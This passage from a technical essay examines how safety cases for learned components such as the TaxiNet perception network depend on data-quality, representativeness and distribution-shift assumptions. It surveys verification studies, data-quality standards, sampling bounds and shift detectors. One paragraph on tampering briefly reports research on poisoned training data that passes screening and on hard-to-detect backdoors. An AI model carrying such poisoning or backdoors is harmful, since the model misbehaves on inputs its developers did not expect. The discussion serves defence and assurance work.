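This number describes future taxiing only under further assumptions. *Closed-loop Analysis* states that the images must be independent samples from the conditions of use, and that those conditions must not change over time. The labels must also be correct, since each row of the matrix depends on the true state recorded for the image. The method has replaced an assumption about the network's outputs with assumptions about the quality of the data used to test it.

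Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculate confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images. But if all the images come from sunny days, adding more sunny-day images would narrow the intervals without making them apply to rain.

The model also simplifies by treating the error at each step as independent of the last. On a real taxiway, a shadow that misleads the network in one image may still be there in the next. The same simplification affects a check that *Closed-loop Analysis* adds to the system. The check rejects an image that the network is likely to misread and takes another. It accepted 82.1% of the test images. If rejections were independent, three in a row would happen about 0.6% of the time, but at night the cause of one rejection might affect every image.

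In her slides, Păsăreanu asks what happens if the data set is not representative. One of her answers is that the system should at least be safe in the average case. This is a reasonable minimum, but the average depends on the mix of conditions in the data, and a system that is safe on average may still be unsafe when an aircraft taxis at night.

### Separating light from dark

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, measured how much the mix of bright and dark images matters. They divided the TaxiNet images by brightness and built a separate confusion matrix for each set. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. When the aircraft was at the centre and heading straight, the network gave the right answer for 964 bright images and reported a left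 heading at the centre for 44. For dark images, the counts were 499 and 621.

They then calculated the worst-case chance that the aircraft would break a limit during two stretches of 20 steps each, assuming a probability of at least 90% that it started at the centre, heading straight.

| Light in the two stretches | Chance of breaking a limit |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
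| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled images | 30.7% |

The pooled figure overstates the risk tenfold in good light and gives little more than half the real risk in the dark. Watson and colleagues warn against taking the probabilities literally, because the model of the aircraft is so coarse. The comparison is more reliable than the individual figures, since every row uses the same model.

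The method also gives a bound for unpredictable lighting. For suitable starting positions, each stretch of 20 steps has at most a 30.6% chance of failure, whether it is bright or dark. The chance of failure over k stretches is at most 1 − 0.694ᵏ, or 84% after five stretches. This bound holds for any order of light and dark, but it is too loose to justify letting this aircraft taxi.

Using separate matrices for each condition still relies on the data-quality assumptions. An expert has to list the relevant conditions in advance and supply representative, labelled images for each. Within a condition, the network's error rates must depend only on the aircraft's position and heading in the coarse model. Dusk fits neither "bright" nor "dark", and Watson and colleagues leave such gradual changes to future work.

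### Later probabilistic models and their assumptions

Even in constant light, a confusion matrix can be misleading because it gives one error rate for a whole range of positions. In the coarse model, "right" covers 2.7 to 8 metres, and the network might be less accurate at 7 metres than at 3. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) warns that an unsafe system can pass verification if the model ignores this variation. The paper replaces each probability with an interval that allows for the variation and the limited sample, then calculates safety for the worst values in the intervals.

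In tests on simulated emergency braking, including one with a real object detector, their safety estimates stayed conservative, while those from simpler models did not. But the intervals come from labelled data, so they cover only conditions like those in which the developers collected the data.

Vin and colleagues reduce the amount of testing instead. For their braking car, the proof about the radar and laser covers 35% of the simulated cases, so ScenicProver can use all its simulation time on the other 65%. After eight hours, this combined method guaranteed that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% from testing the whole car, both at 99.8% confidence. Fifteen minutes of the combined method gave a better guarantee than eight hours of testing the whole car. For a drone flying along a wall, the guarantee rose from 99.61% to 99.81%, which halves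 the upper bound on the failure rate.

The calculation for the combined evidence is a weighted average. If p₁ and p₂ are the guaranteed probabilities inside and outside the proven conditions, and q is the share of cases inside them, then

overall guarantee = p₁q + p₂(1 − q)

Suppose a proof gives p₁ = 1 and tests give p₂ = 0.92. With q = 0.35, the guarantee is 94.8%. In a rainy region where q is 0.10, the guarantee falls to 92.8% with the same proof and tests. The guarantee therefore depends on whether the simulated mix of weather and traffic matches the mix where the system is used.

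Vin and colleagues also assume that the manufacturers' guarantees are true, that their separate pieces of evidence are independent, and that the brakes perform as stated with a probability of at least 99%. They leave differences between the simulator and the real world to future work. In the braking study, the "learned" camera's output is the true distance plus a little random noise. The study therefore shows how to combine evidence about a learned component without testing a real neural network.

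Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, address the move to a new environment. They use data from the original environment to build intervals for the network's error rates and calculate a minimum probability of safety, 1 − β. They then collect data in the new environment and estimate the probability, 1 − γ, that its error rates fall within the same intervals. The resulting guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe in the new environment with a probability of at least 1 − β.

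Peper and colleagues tested this on a simulated vehicle that has to reach a target without hitting a barrier. In four data sets from the original environment, the confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten greatly altered environments, it was zero, and the vehicle succeeded in at most 50.5% of runs, compared with 100% in the original. The researchers left out smaller changes because they could not establish whether those environments fell outside the model.

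The reported confidence is also a median over all the vehicle's possible states, because some states had too little data for a reliable figure. A median can stay high when error rates have changed in only a few states. For TaxiNet, those states could include the edges of the taxiway, where the local specifications are strictest.

To calculate the confidence, engineers need recordings from the new environment that pair each estimate with the true state. An airport could collect them during a trial by fitting an aircraft with accurate positioning equipment. In ordinary operation, the system has the estimates but not the true states.

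## Turning "good data" into statements that can be tested

The probabilities in the TaxiNet studies hold only if the test images are representative and correctly labelled. A safety case may reduce such a condition to "the data are of good quality", which nobody can test as it stands. Engineers have to break it into statements that each name a property of the data, a way to measure it and a result that counts as a pass. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a group that includes Airbus, Renault and the French railway SNCF, lists data quality and representativeness among the seven main challenges in certifying systems with learned components.

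### What the standards require

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish the 5259 series on data quality for machine learning. The part on measurement, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), lists 23 characteristics, including accuracy, completeness, currentness, balance and representativeness. It defines a data quality requirement as a property of the data together with acceptance criteria that depend on how and where the data will be used. The older ISO 8000 series also treats quality as conformance to stated requirements. The same data can therefore meet one requirement and fail another, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. For example, pictures of sunny streets may be suitable for a classifier that works only by day but not for one that also has to work at dusk.

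Most of the standard's measures are simple ratios:

score = (items that meet the requirement) / (items to which the requirement applies)

The numerator is the hard part to determine. For one kind of accuracy, the standard defines it as the number of items with accurate values but gives no method for deciding whether a value is accurate. To fill such gaps, Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026) implemented 20 of the measures in working software in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*. They found that some measures, such as the share of missing values, need only the data. Others need a parameter, such as a permitted range, which an expert can set or the software can learn from clean reference data. The rest need human judgement, and they put representativeness in this group.

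Sorting data-quality assumptions by the evidence needed to check them also helps in a safety argument. Some checks need only one record, such as an image with its label, while others need the whole dataset. Checking whether a label is right requires information about the street in the picture, and checking for tampering requires evidence about the people who handled the data. The table sorts the pedestrian classifier's assumptions this way, using invented figures.

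| Evidence needed | Testable wording | Check | What passing leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record | Every image has a capture time, an exposure of 0.1 to 20 milliseconds and a label from the agreed list | Compare each record with the rules | That the time, exposure and label are correct |
| The whole set | Each combination of day, dusk or night with dry or wet weather has at least 2,000 images, and no drive supplies both training and test images | Count images and compare drive numbers | That the list of conditions is complete and the mix matches real streets |
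| The world behind the record | In a random sample of 3,000 images, no label disagrees with an independent record of who was in the road | Compare labels with that record | That the other labels are correct, and that the independent record is too |
| Someone's intent | Only approved staff could change the images, and every file matches the fingerprint taken at collection | Review access logs and recompute the fingerprints | That the approved staff and the original source were honest |

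### Why wrong values pass record checks

Companies often write rules about single records into a data contract, an agreement between the team that produces the data and the team that uses them. According to TechTarget's *Understanding data contracts for AI projects*, a typical contract covers field types, missing values, valid ranges and how recent the data must be. It can also state the unit of each field. Software can check that a field contains a number between 0 and 100, but it cannot determine from the number alone whether the producer used the agreed unit.

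A range check has the same weakness against any fault that replaces one valid value with another. A miscalibrated sensor can pass the check, just like the attacker who lowers every engine-speed reading in the gearbox by a tenth, because the wrong values are still within the allowed range. A weather field that has not changed since the morning may still contain "dry" during afternoon rain. A time limit can catch this stale value, but only if the timestamp shows when the weather was measured, not when the system last sent the record. An expert also has to set the limit, because the value "dry" doesn't indicate how soon it goes out of date.

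Labels can be consistently wrong. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) ask whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. If labellers are instructed to choose "cyclist" but the braking requirement counts that person as a pedestrian, every such label is wrong for that requirement. Checking that each label is on the agreed list and that labellers agree with each other would not reveal the error.

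Jung and colleagues measured how well different checks respond to faults. They used a table of 1,000 hospital records. The software learned its parameters from uncorrupted records, and they then corrupted half of the values in the affected columns of the remaining records. Each figure below is the change in a score that runs from 0 to 1. A dash marks a combination they could not evaluate.

| Check | Extreme values | Wrong unit | Typing errors | Swapped values |
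|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value within learned range | −0.348 | 0.000 | – | – |
| Value on learned list | −0.448 | −0.416 | −0.488 | −0.004 |
| Relations between columns | – | – | −0.509 | −0.887 |
| Distribution of each column | −0.283 | −0.381 | −0.373 | −0.142 |

The researchers imitated a wrong unit by dividing half of the values by 100. The results stayed inside the learned range, so the range check did not detect the errors. Swapping a value for another from the same column barely affected the list check, because the replacement was already on the list. The check on relations between columns, which uses rules such as "a given postcode always goes with the same city", caught most swaps.

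Several different checks are therefore much better than one, and in this experiment at least four of the measures reacted to each kind of fault. But a check that learns from reference data also reproduces the errors and gaps in that data. Jung and colleagues note that the list check accepts a wrong value if it occurs in the reference data and rejects a correct value if it does not.

Rejecting unusual records can also harm a data set. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) distinguishes errors that software can detect directly, such as a missing value, from indicators that someone has to judge, such as an outlier. A picture of a child lying in the road at night is an outlier but may be accurate. Developers who delete it automatically improve the outlier score but lose an example that the classifier needs.

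### Checking the whole set

Ashmore and colleagues call a data set balanced if its features and classes appear in suitable proportions, and they describe class imbalance as straightforward to detect. Coverage is harder to check because it concerns the conditions in which the system will work. Developers can search for large ranges of input values with no examples, and Ashmore and colleagues recommend that the system detect when an input falls in the middle of one.

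No data set can fill every region. If engineers describe a street scene by ten factors with three values each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, more than five times the number of TaxiNet test images. Someone has to choose which combinations matter, and the safety argument relies on that choice. The chosen combinations should also cover faults elsewhere in the system. Ashmore and colleagues distinguish a fly on the camera lens, which is part of normal operating conditions, from a cracked lens, which is a failure. They describe measuring coverage of the operating conditions as an open challenge.

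Tests also require independence between the training and test sets. If neighbouring frames of one video end up in both, the classifier can score well by recognising a street it has already seen. Separating the sets by drive prevents this, but other clues can still leak the answer. In medical data, for example, patient numbers may have distinctive values for people who already have a diagnosis, and a model that uses those numbers will do worse on new patients.

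Engineers often check that two sets have the same distribution by comparing one feature at a time, which can miss a dangerous difference. Suppose that in both the training set and a second set, half of the people are children and half of the images show night scenes. If every child in the training set appears by day, but half of the children in the second set appear at night, the separate comparisons still pass. Engineers can also run comparisons like these on unlabelled operating data, though there are further limits on what a match can prove there.

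### How much a random sample can show

Suppose a condition occurs in a proportion p of all images. The probability that a random sample of n independent images contains no example of it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a condition is present in 1 of 10,000 images, a sample as large as the 11,108 TaxiNet images has a probability of 0.9999¹¹¹⁰⁸, or about 0.33, of containing no example of it. The developers would need about 30,000 images for a 95% chance of including at least one, and they could learn very little about the error rate in that condition from a single example.

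A similar calculation shows what a test without failures can support. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n successes in a row is also (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that the test does not rule out at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With 11,108 independent trials and no failures, the upper bound is about 0.027%, or 1 failure in 3,700. To support the limit of 10⁻⁵ suggested for the gearbox, engineers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. If they saw one failure, they would need about 474,000 trials in total.

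The two results together show that a bound on the average failure rate cannot rule out constant failure in a rare condition. A classifier that fails on every image with the 1-in-10,000 condition, and on no others, has a 33% chance of passing a test on 11,108 random images without a failure. The bound of 1 in 3,700 would still be true, because the classifier's overall failure rate is only 1 in 10,000.

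To show that the failure rate within the condition is below about 3%, developers need around 100 examples of it without a failure. Finding that many by random sampling would take about a million images. Collecting them deliberately takes much less work, but the resulting set doesn't have the same mix of conditions as real use, so calculating the overall failure rate requires a weighted average like the one in ScenicProver.

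Both formulas, like the TaxiNet error rates, assume that the sample is representative and its members are independent. Video frames are often not independent because neighbouring frames look alike. If 11,108 frames came from 100 taxi runs, and all frames from one run succeeded or failed together, the test would contain only 100 independent trials. The upper bound would then be about 3%, more than a hundred times higher. Van Wesel and Goodloe write that the assumption of independent, identically distributed samples is always invalid to some degree, because operating data rarely have the same distribution as training data.

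### Comparing records with the world

Before deployment, engineers can check a random sample of labels against the ground truth. If 3,000 labels contain no errors, the rule above gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the share of wrong labels, assuming the comparison itself is reliable. Having a second person look at the same picture may not make it reliable, because if darkness hides a pedestrian, both people may agree that the road is empty. A laser scan or an observer on the street would give independent evidence but cost more.

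Automatic labelling can repeat one mistake many times. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) documents a detector that labelled unusually large market moves. Its threshold should have been ten standard deviations, but the software divided each two-minute move by the standard deviation for one second. This left out a factor of √120, about 11, and lowered the real threshold to 0.91 standard deviations. Random movement exceeds that level about 36% of the time, and the detector produced 487 false detections. The researchers found the fault only when they derived the false-alarm rate and compared it with a simulation.

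In the same project, an automated step wrongly changed the release time of statements by the US central bank's interest-rate committee from 14:00 to 13:30, based on a report of an announcement that did not exist. Both times have the right format and fall within normal working hours, so only the bank's own press releases could show which was right.

Language models can now perform some checks that once needed a person. Jung and colleagues had a model judge whether the values in each hospital record were correct in context. For all four kinds of fault in the table above, including wrong units and swapped values, the score fell by 0.465 to 0.567 when half the values were wrong. This is a large improvement on a range check, but it is slow. The researchers estimate that checking 41 million taxi records would take about two weeks, while each of the other checks took less than two minutes. The model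 also has no access to the hospital. It can only compare a value with what it learned in training and with the rest of the record, so a wrong value that fits the patient's other details may pass.

### Describing data that nobody has seen

A safety case has to cover images that the camera has not yet taken. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the task of verifying a learned model as

D, M ⊨ P

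which means that the model M has the property P on the data D. Here D stands for data, not for Jackson and Zave's domain assumptions. It includes the available data, which developers use for training and testing, and the unseen data on which the model will have to work.

Engineers cannot prove P for every possible distribution of data. A model is meant to work only on distributions that occur in the real world, and no useful pedestrian classifier would remain accurate on arbitrary patterns of pixels. Someone therefore has to describe the real-world distributions. Wing asks whether that description would rest on the same assumptions as the model, and why anyone should then trust the description.

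Suppose the developers of the pedestrian classifier assume that people in the road are standing or walking. They collect pictures of upright pedestrians for training, describe the unseen data in the same way, and verify the classifier against that description. The verification succeeds, but neither the training data nor the verification could reveal that people sometimes fall over in the road.

Wing suggests two ways to avoid the circular reasoning. One is to validate the description of the data by a separate method, such as statistical tests of how well it fits. The other is to start with a description small enough for a person to inspect, then refine it as verification produces counterexamples. This may require changing the data description, the model or the property.

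Either approach helps most when it adds evidence the developers did not already have. A statistical test on the original pictures would confirm that pedestrians are upright, whereas accident records or pictures collected by another team might not. Inspection at least puts the assumption in writing, where a reviewer can question it. Wing notes that traditional verification has the same problem, because engineers must assume that their description of a program's environment is correct. The practical difference is size, since "No slope steeper than 20%" is one line that a road survey can check, unlike any full description of camera images.

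### What partial checks achieve

Simple checks are useful despite these limits, because many everyday data faults are simple. *Data validation for machine learning*, a 2019 summary of a paper from Google, reports that hundreds of product teams used the company's system to check several petabytes of production data a day.

*Moving Fast With Broken Data*, a study from Meta, examines models that the company frequently retrains on the latest batch of data. Engineering bugs corrupt some features in almost every batch, so requiring perfect data would stop nearly every update. Blocking too many batches leaves outdated models in use, while blocking too few leads the company to deploy broken ones. Meta's system summarises each batch to help decide whether to block it. In a case study with Instagram data, its precision, the share of alarms that were justified, averaged 2.1 times that of a baseline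 method. Precision does not count missed faults, so a safety argument would also need the number of corrupted batches that passed.

Jung and colleagues tested whether their scores drop when data faults harm a model. They trained a classifier on synthetic patient records to predict which patients would fall, then added realistic faults to the test records. One fault subtracted 100 years from some patients' ages, as a system might if it stored only two digits of the birth year. Another assigned patients to the wrong risk level. Without these faults, the classifier had a 0.879 chance of giving a higher predicted risk to a patient who fell than to one who did not. With half of the cells in the affected columns wrong, that chance dropped to 0.776. The range score dropped from 1 to 0.5 because the altered ages were impossible.

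This supports using the checks to warn of common damage. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar faults, since the researchers chose the errors and increased them all together, and they acknowledge that injected errors may differ from real ones. In a safety case, the checks can reasonably support the claim that all ages are within the permitted range, but the claim that the ages are correct needs other evidence.

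### Tampering and combinations of data

A security check such as a digital fingerprint can show that a file has not changed since someone computed the fingerprint, but the file may already have been harmful. Ashmore and colleagues advise developers to obtain data from trustworthy sources and protect it in transit, because detecting backdoors, which make a model misbehave on particular inputs, is an open challenge.

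Two results from late 2026 support this advice. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi et al., 2026) found that harmful training data could pass screening and still make a small research model behave in ways its developers would not want. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that adding clean data to poisoned data can strengthen the harmful effect.

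Quality may therefore belong to a set of data and not to its individual records, even when no attacker is involved. Ashmore and colleagues mention image sets in which the background is wrongly correlated with the type of animal. A model trained on such a set can learn to recognise the background even if every picture is accurate and every label is correct. Developers who combine two approved data sets need to check the combined set again, because neither approval covers the correlations that the combination creates.

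## What unlabelled operating data can and cannot show

In operation, inputs arrive without right answers, so a monitor has only the inputs and whatever the learned component computes from them. What it can detect depends on the kind of shift. If x is an input and y is its right answer, their joint probability has two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is how often an input x occurs, and P(y | x) is the probability that y is the right answer for that input. Covariate shift changes P(x), and concept shift changes P(y | x). Unlabelled data are a sample from P(x) alone, so they can reveal covariate shift but contain no direct evidence about P(y | x). *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that testing for concept shift requires post-deployment labels, which take time and money to collect.

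Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual definition of concept shift breaks down when operating inputs fall outside the range of the training inputs. If no training image shows a person lying in the road, the training data contain no right answer for such an image, so there is no earlier answer to compare with the new one.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

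Suppose the pedestrian classifier goes into use in a city where 10% of images show an e-scooter rider and nobody else, and it outputs "no pedestrian" for all of these. In world A, the braking requirement treats riders as vehicles, so these outputs are correct, and the classifier is wrong on 5% of images for other reasons. In world B, the city has reclassified riders as pedestrians and the requirement follows the law, so the classifier is also wrong on those 10%, for a total of 15%. The streets, the camera and the images are the same in both worlds.

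Let T be any monitor that reads a batch of unlabelled images and either raises an alarm or stays silent. T may also use the training data, the classifier's reports and its confidence in them, because all of these are the same in both worlds. It follows that

P(T raises an alarm in world A) = P(T raises an alarm in world B)

If engineers limit false alarms in world A to 5%, T has at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm in world B. A larger batch or a better algorithm cannot change this. Engineers could learn about the new rule by reading the law, but not by studying the images.

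A few labels are enough to distinguish the worlds. Suppose someone supplies the right answer for n randomly chosen images and engineers count the classifier's errors. They want at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when the error rate is 5%, and an 80% chance of an alarm when it is 15%. The usual normal approximation gives

n ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.15 × 0.85)) / (0.15 − 0.05)]² ≈ 43.4

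or about 45 labels. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the values that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% and 20% of the time. Because errors come in whole numbers, an exact calculation gives a slightly larger sample. With 52 labels and an alarm at six or more errors, the chance of a false alarm is 4.5% and the chance of detection is 81%.

Small changes need far more labels. By the same formula, detecting a rise in the error rate from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 8,000.

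### Learning with the option to reject

No procedure can guarantee a classifier's accuracy on every possible set of operating inputs. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) therefore allows the procedure either to accept and output a classifier h, or to reject. The procedure receives labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled examples from the operating distribution. Two conditions must each hold with high probability. Soundness requires that if the procedure accepts, h has an error rate of at most ε on the operating distribution. Completeness requires the procedure to accept if the operating inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, which rules out always rejecting.

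A poster by Stavropoulos, *Efficiently Certifiable Guarantees for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives the example of two hospitals. Hospital A has patient records with treatment outcomes, while Hospital B has records without outcomes and wants to use a model trained on A's data. The poster's procedure assumes nothing about which patients B treats, but its basic form assumes that a single rule of a known type gives the right answers at both hospitals, which excludes concept shift.

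One way to build the test uses the boundary between "yes" and "no". Suppose the true rule is a halfspace, so this boundary is flat. Hospital A's labelled examples narrow down where the boundary can lie, and the remaining candidates disagree only in a region around it. The test counts how many of Hospital B's patients fall in that region. If few do, h must be right about almost all the others, whichever candidate is true.

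Another method, moment matching, averages the input variables and their products over the operating data, and rejects the data if any average differs too much from its training value. It works for rules that lie between two simple polynomials whose values are close together on the training inputs. If the averages match, the polynomials stay close on the operating inputs too, so an error that is low in training stays low in operation.

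Both methods avoid comparing the two distributions in full. Stavropoulos points out in the poster that the number of samples needed for a full comparison can grow exponentially with the number of input variables.

### The term that only labels can reveal

In practice, one rule may not fit both sets of data perfectly. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives a standard form of the general guarantee:

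operating error of h ≤ training error of h + λ + discrepancy

To find the discrepancy, engineers compare h with every other classifier in a chosen class. They measure how much more often the two disagree on operating inputs than on training inputs, and take the largest increase. This needs no labels. The joint error λ is the smallest total error that any one classifier f in the class achieves on the two distributions:

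λ = min over f of [training error of f + operating error of f]

Calculating λ requires the right answers for the operating inputs. In the scooter example, the unlabelled data are consistent with more than one value of λ. Suppose the training data came from world A and the class includes a classifier that makes no errors there. The inputs have not changed, so the discrepancy is zero. If the car operates in world A, λ is also zero and the bound on h's error is 5%. If it operates in world B, the right answers for scooter images are reversed, so every classifier gets each of these images wrong either in training or in operation. λ is then 10% and the bound is 15%, which is exactly h's true error.

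Klivans and colleagues prove that no cleverer procedure can avoid this. They keep the inputs the same and reverse every label, which makes λ equal to 1. Completeness requires the procedure to accept when nothing has changed, and soundness requires the classifier it then outputs to be accurate. The procedure receives the same data when the labels are reversed, so it accepts the same classifier, which is now almost always wrong. They describe the example as contrived, and a total reversal is unlikely, but the scooter case needs only one change in a rule.

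Later work has tightened the rest of the guarantee. The 2023 moment-matching theorem allows an error of up to 32λ + ε, which exceeds 100% once λ is above about 3%. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) reduced this to λ plus the best achievable training error plus ε. Stavropoulos removed the training-error term from the general bound by changing the training objective, but λ remains.

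A safety case that relies on any of these guarantees therefore has to list "λ is small" as an assumption. The evidence for this assumption may be strong for a classifier that recognises people, since a person in a dark coat at dusk is still a person, but it would be much weaker for a model that predicts what customers want.

### Which classifiers the theorems cover

The 2024 discrepancy tests are easier to run because they hold h fixed. The older definition of discrepancy compares every pair of classifiers in a class, and deciding whether it is small is computationally intractable in general. For rules that combine several halfspaces, Chandrasekaran and colleagues check only that few operating inputs lie near h's boundary and that the inputs are not too spread out. These checks take a reasonable amount of computing even with many variables, so a hospital could test a model trained elsewhere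 on a much larger computer. The test also accepts many harmless shifts, whereas completeness alone would let it reject any shift.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to neural networks that predict a number. The networks may have any fixed depth, but their activation functions must be Lipschitz, meaning that the change in output is never more than a fixed multiple of the change in input.

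| Work | Rules covered | Training inputs must be |
|---|---|---|
| Klivans and colleagues, 2023 | Halfspaces and their intersections, decision trees, small logical formulas | Normally distributed, log-concave (a family that includes the normal) or uniform, depending on the rule |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2024 | Also quadratic boundaries, shallow logic circuits and convex regions that depend on few variables | Normally distributed or uniform, depending on the rule |
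| Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025 | Neural networks with Lipschitz activations | Bounded and hypercontractive, or with extreme values that become rare faster than exponentially |

Roughly, inputs are hypercontractive if simple polynomials of them seldom take values far above their typical size. The 2025 theorems assume nothing about the operating inputs, but they assume a limit on how extreme the correct labels can be in operation. The paper proves that some such limit is necessary, so even these results rely on an assumption about labels that nobody has collected.

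For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and bounded training inputs, the running time grows only polynomially, so it is tractable in theory. For deeper networks it can grow exponentially. For a network of depth 3 with 64 units in its first layer and a target error of 0.1, the general formula gives more than 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, ignoring constants. Networks that process camera images are usually much larger.

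For some rules, any procedure of this kind needs too many examples to be practical. Klivans and colleagues prove that, for convex regions in general, any such procedure needs at least 2^(0.04d) examples when the number of input variables, d, is large. At d = 1,000, that is about a trillion examples.

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that without the conditions on the training inputs, the task is hard even for halfspaces. An efficient method that works without these conditions would also solve a long-standing problem in learning theory.

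### Comparing batches of inputs

Engineers who monitor large networks mostly use methods with weaker guarantees. A two-sample test measures the difference between a reference batch and an operating batch, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. The test can compare raw inputs, features inside the network, or the network's outputs. For cases where labels are unavailable, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes comparing outputs with those from an earlier period. But a classifier that starts to miss some pedestrians and to report pedestrians where there are none may produce the same share of "pedestrian" reports as before.

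These tests measure change in the inputs, not the model's error. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that tests on individual input variables can therefore cause unnecessary retraining. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, found a harmless shift in hospital data. They trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days, then applied it to later records in half-year batches. Its performance hardly dropped, so an alarm would have been right that the records had changed but of little use to the hospital.

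The same study shows the opposite problem. The researchers compared several methods on three shifts known to make classifiers perform worse. One was CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs that shows the same ten kinds of object as the CIFAR-10 training images but was assembled in a subtly different way. The table gives the share of 50-input batches on which each method raised an alarm.

| Method | Heart disease records | CIFAR-10.1 photographs | Tissue slides |
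|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test using a classifier | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Two-sample test using a deep kernel | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Black-box shift detection (compares outputs) | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Detectron (disagreement) | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M (disagreement) | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The researchers set every method to a false-alarm rate of 10%. On the photographs, the three tests at the top of the table therefore did about as well as random alarms, even though the classifier's accuracy had fallen.

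The last two methods look for inputs for which the training data do not determine the answer. D3M, the researchers' own method, generates many variants of the classifier's last layer that are plausible given the training data. It finds the variant that disagrees most often with the classifier and records the disagreement rate for batches of familiar inputs. In operation, it raises an alarm if the rate for a new batch is higher than for 90% of the familiar batches. Detectron instead retrains a model during operation and needs access to the training data.

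Disagreement is a better guide to error than a change in inputs, but D3M's results varied widely. Its detection rate on the heart records had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs. And in the scooter example, the variants would disagree just as much in world B as in world A.

### From a batch to the next input

Even a justified "accept" for a batch concerns average performance, whereas a car's braking for a pedestrian depends on the current image. If a classifier is right about 950 of 1,000 images, the batch test does not identify the other 50. The next image may also come from different conditions, for example if the batch was recorded in the afternoon and it is now dusk.

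Some learners can reject individual inputs. Klivans, Patel and colleagues study a version in which the learner may reject at most a share ε of training inputs, and the chance that it accepts an operating input and misclassifies it must also be at most ε. They prove that, with no assumptions about the distributions, any efficient procedure for accepting or rejecting whole batches can be used to build an efficient learner of this kind. The construction divides the inputs into regions and rejects those where operating inputs are far more common than training inputs. In the other direction, a learner that rejects individual inputs yields a batch test that tolerates a moderate shift, and *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) uses this fact.

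Even when the learner can reject individual inputs, the guarantee is only an average over all operating inputs. Suppose ε is 1%. If the learner accepts every input, at most 1% of its answers are wrong. If conditions have changed so much that it accepts only 2% of inputs, half of its answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. A safety case should therefore report the acceptance rate in operation alongside ε.

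Out-of-distribution detectors also score one input at a time. Some measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data, and others measure how uncertain the classifier is about which of its known labels to choose. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither quantity shows whether the input comes from a different distribution. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes, and its training does not require it to learn features that separate those classes from everything else.

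In one experiment, they trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. A distance-based detector ranked a dog as less familiar than a picture of an aeroplane, cat or truck only 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. They also tested uncertainty-based detectors on 14 larger image models. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, these detectors accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

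The opposite error also occurs. The classifier can be uncertain about a familiar image simply because the image contains several objects and more than one label fits.

Li, Lu and colleagues tried the obvious remedies. On a difficult set of unfamiliar images, any detector using the features of even the largest model they tested would still have an error of over 5%. Training a classifier to be uncertain about a collection of outliers helped with most new kinds of object but reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar ones. Adding an "anything else" class worked only when its examples resembled the unfamiliar objects that came later. A network trained with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of "anything else" recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.

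These results concern the general claim that a detector can recognise whatever is new. They don't rule out a detector with a narrower purpose. If engineers know that fog or a cracked lens is likely, they can collect examples and train a detector on them. They can then claim in the safety case that the system detects fog and cracked lenses, and test that claim.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

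A more direct approach is to estimate the error rate itself. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%, so its average confidence over a batch estimates its accuracy on that batch. Neural networks are often overconfident, and developers correct this using labelled data from before deployment.

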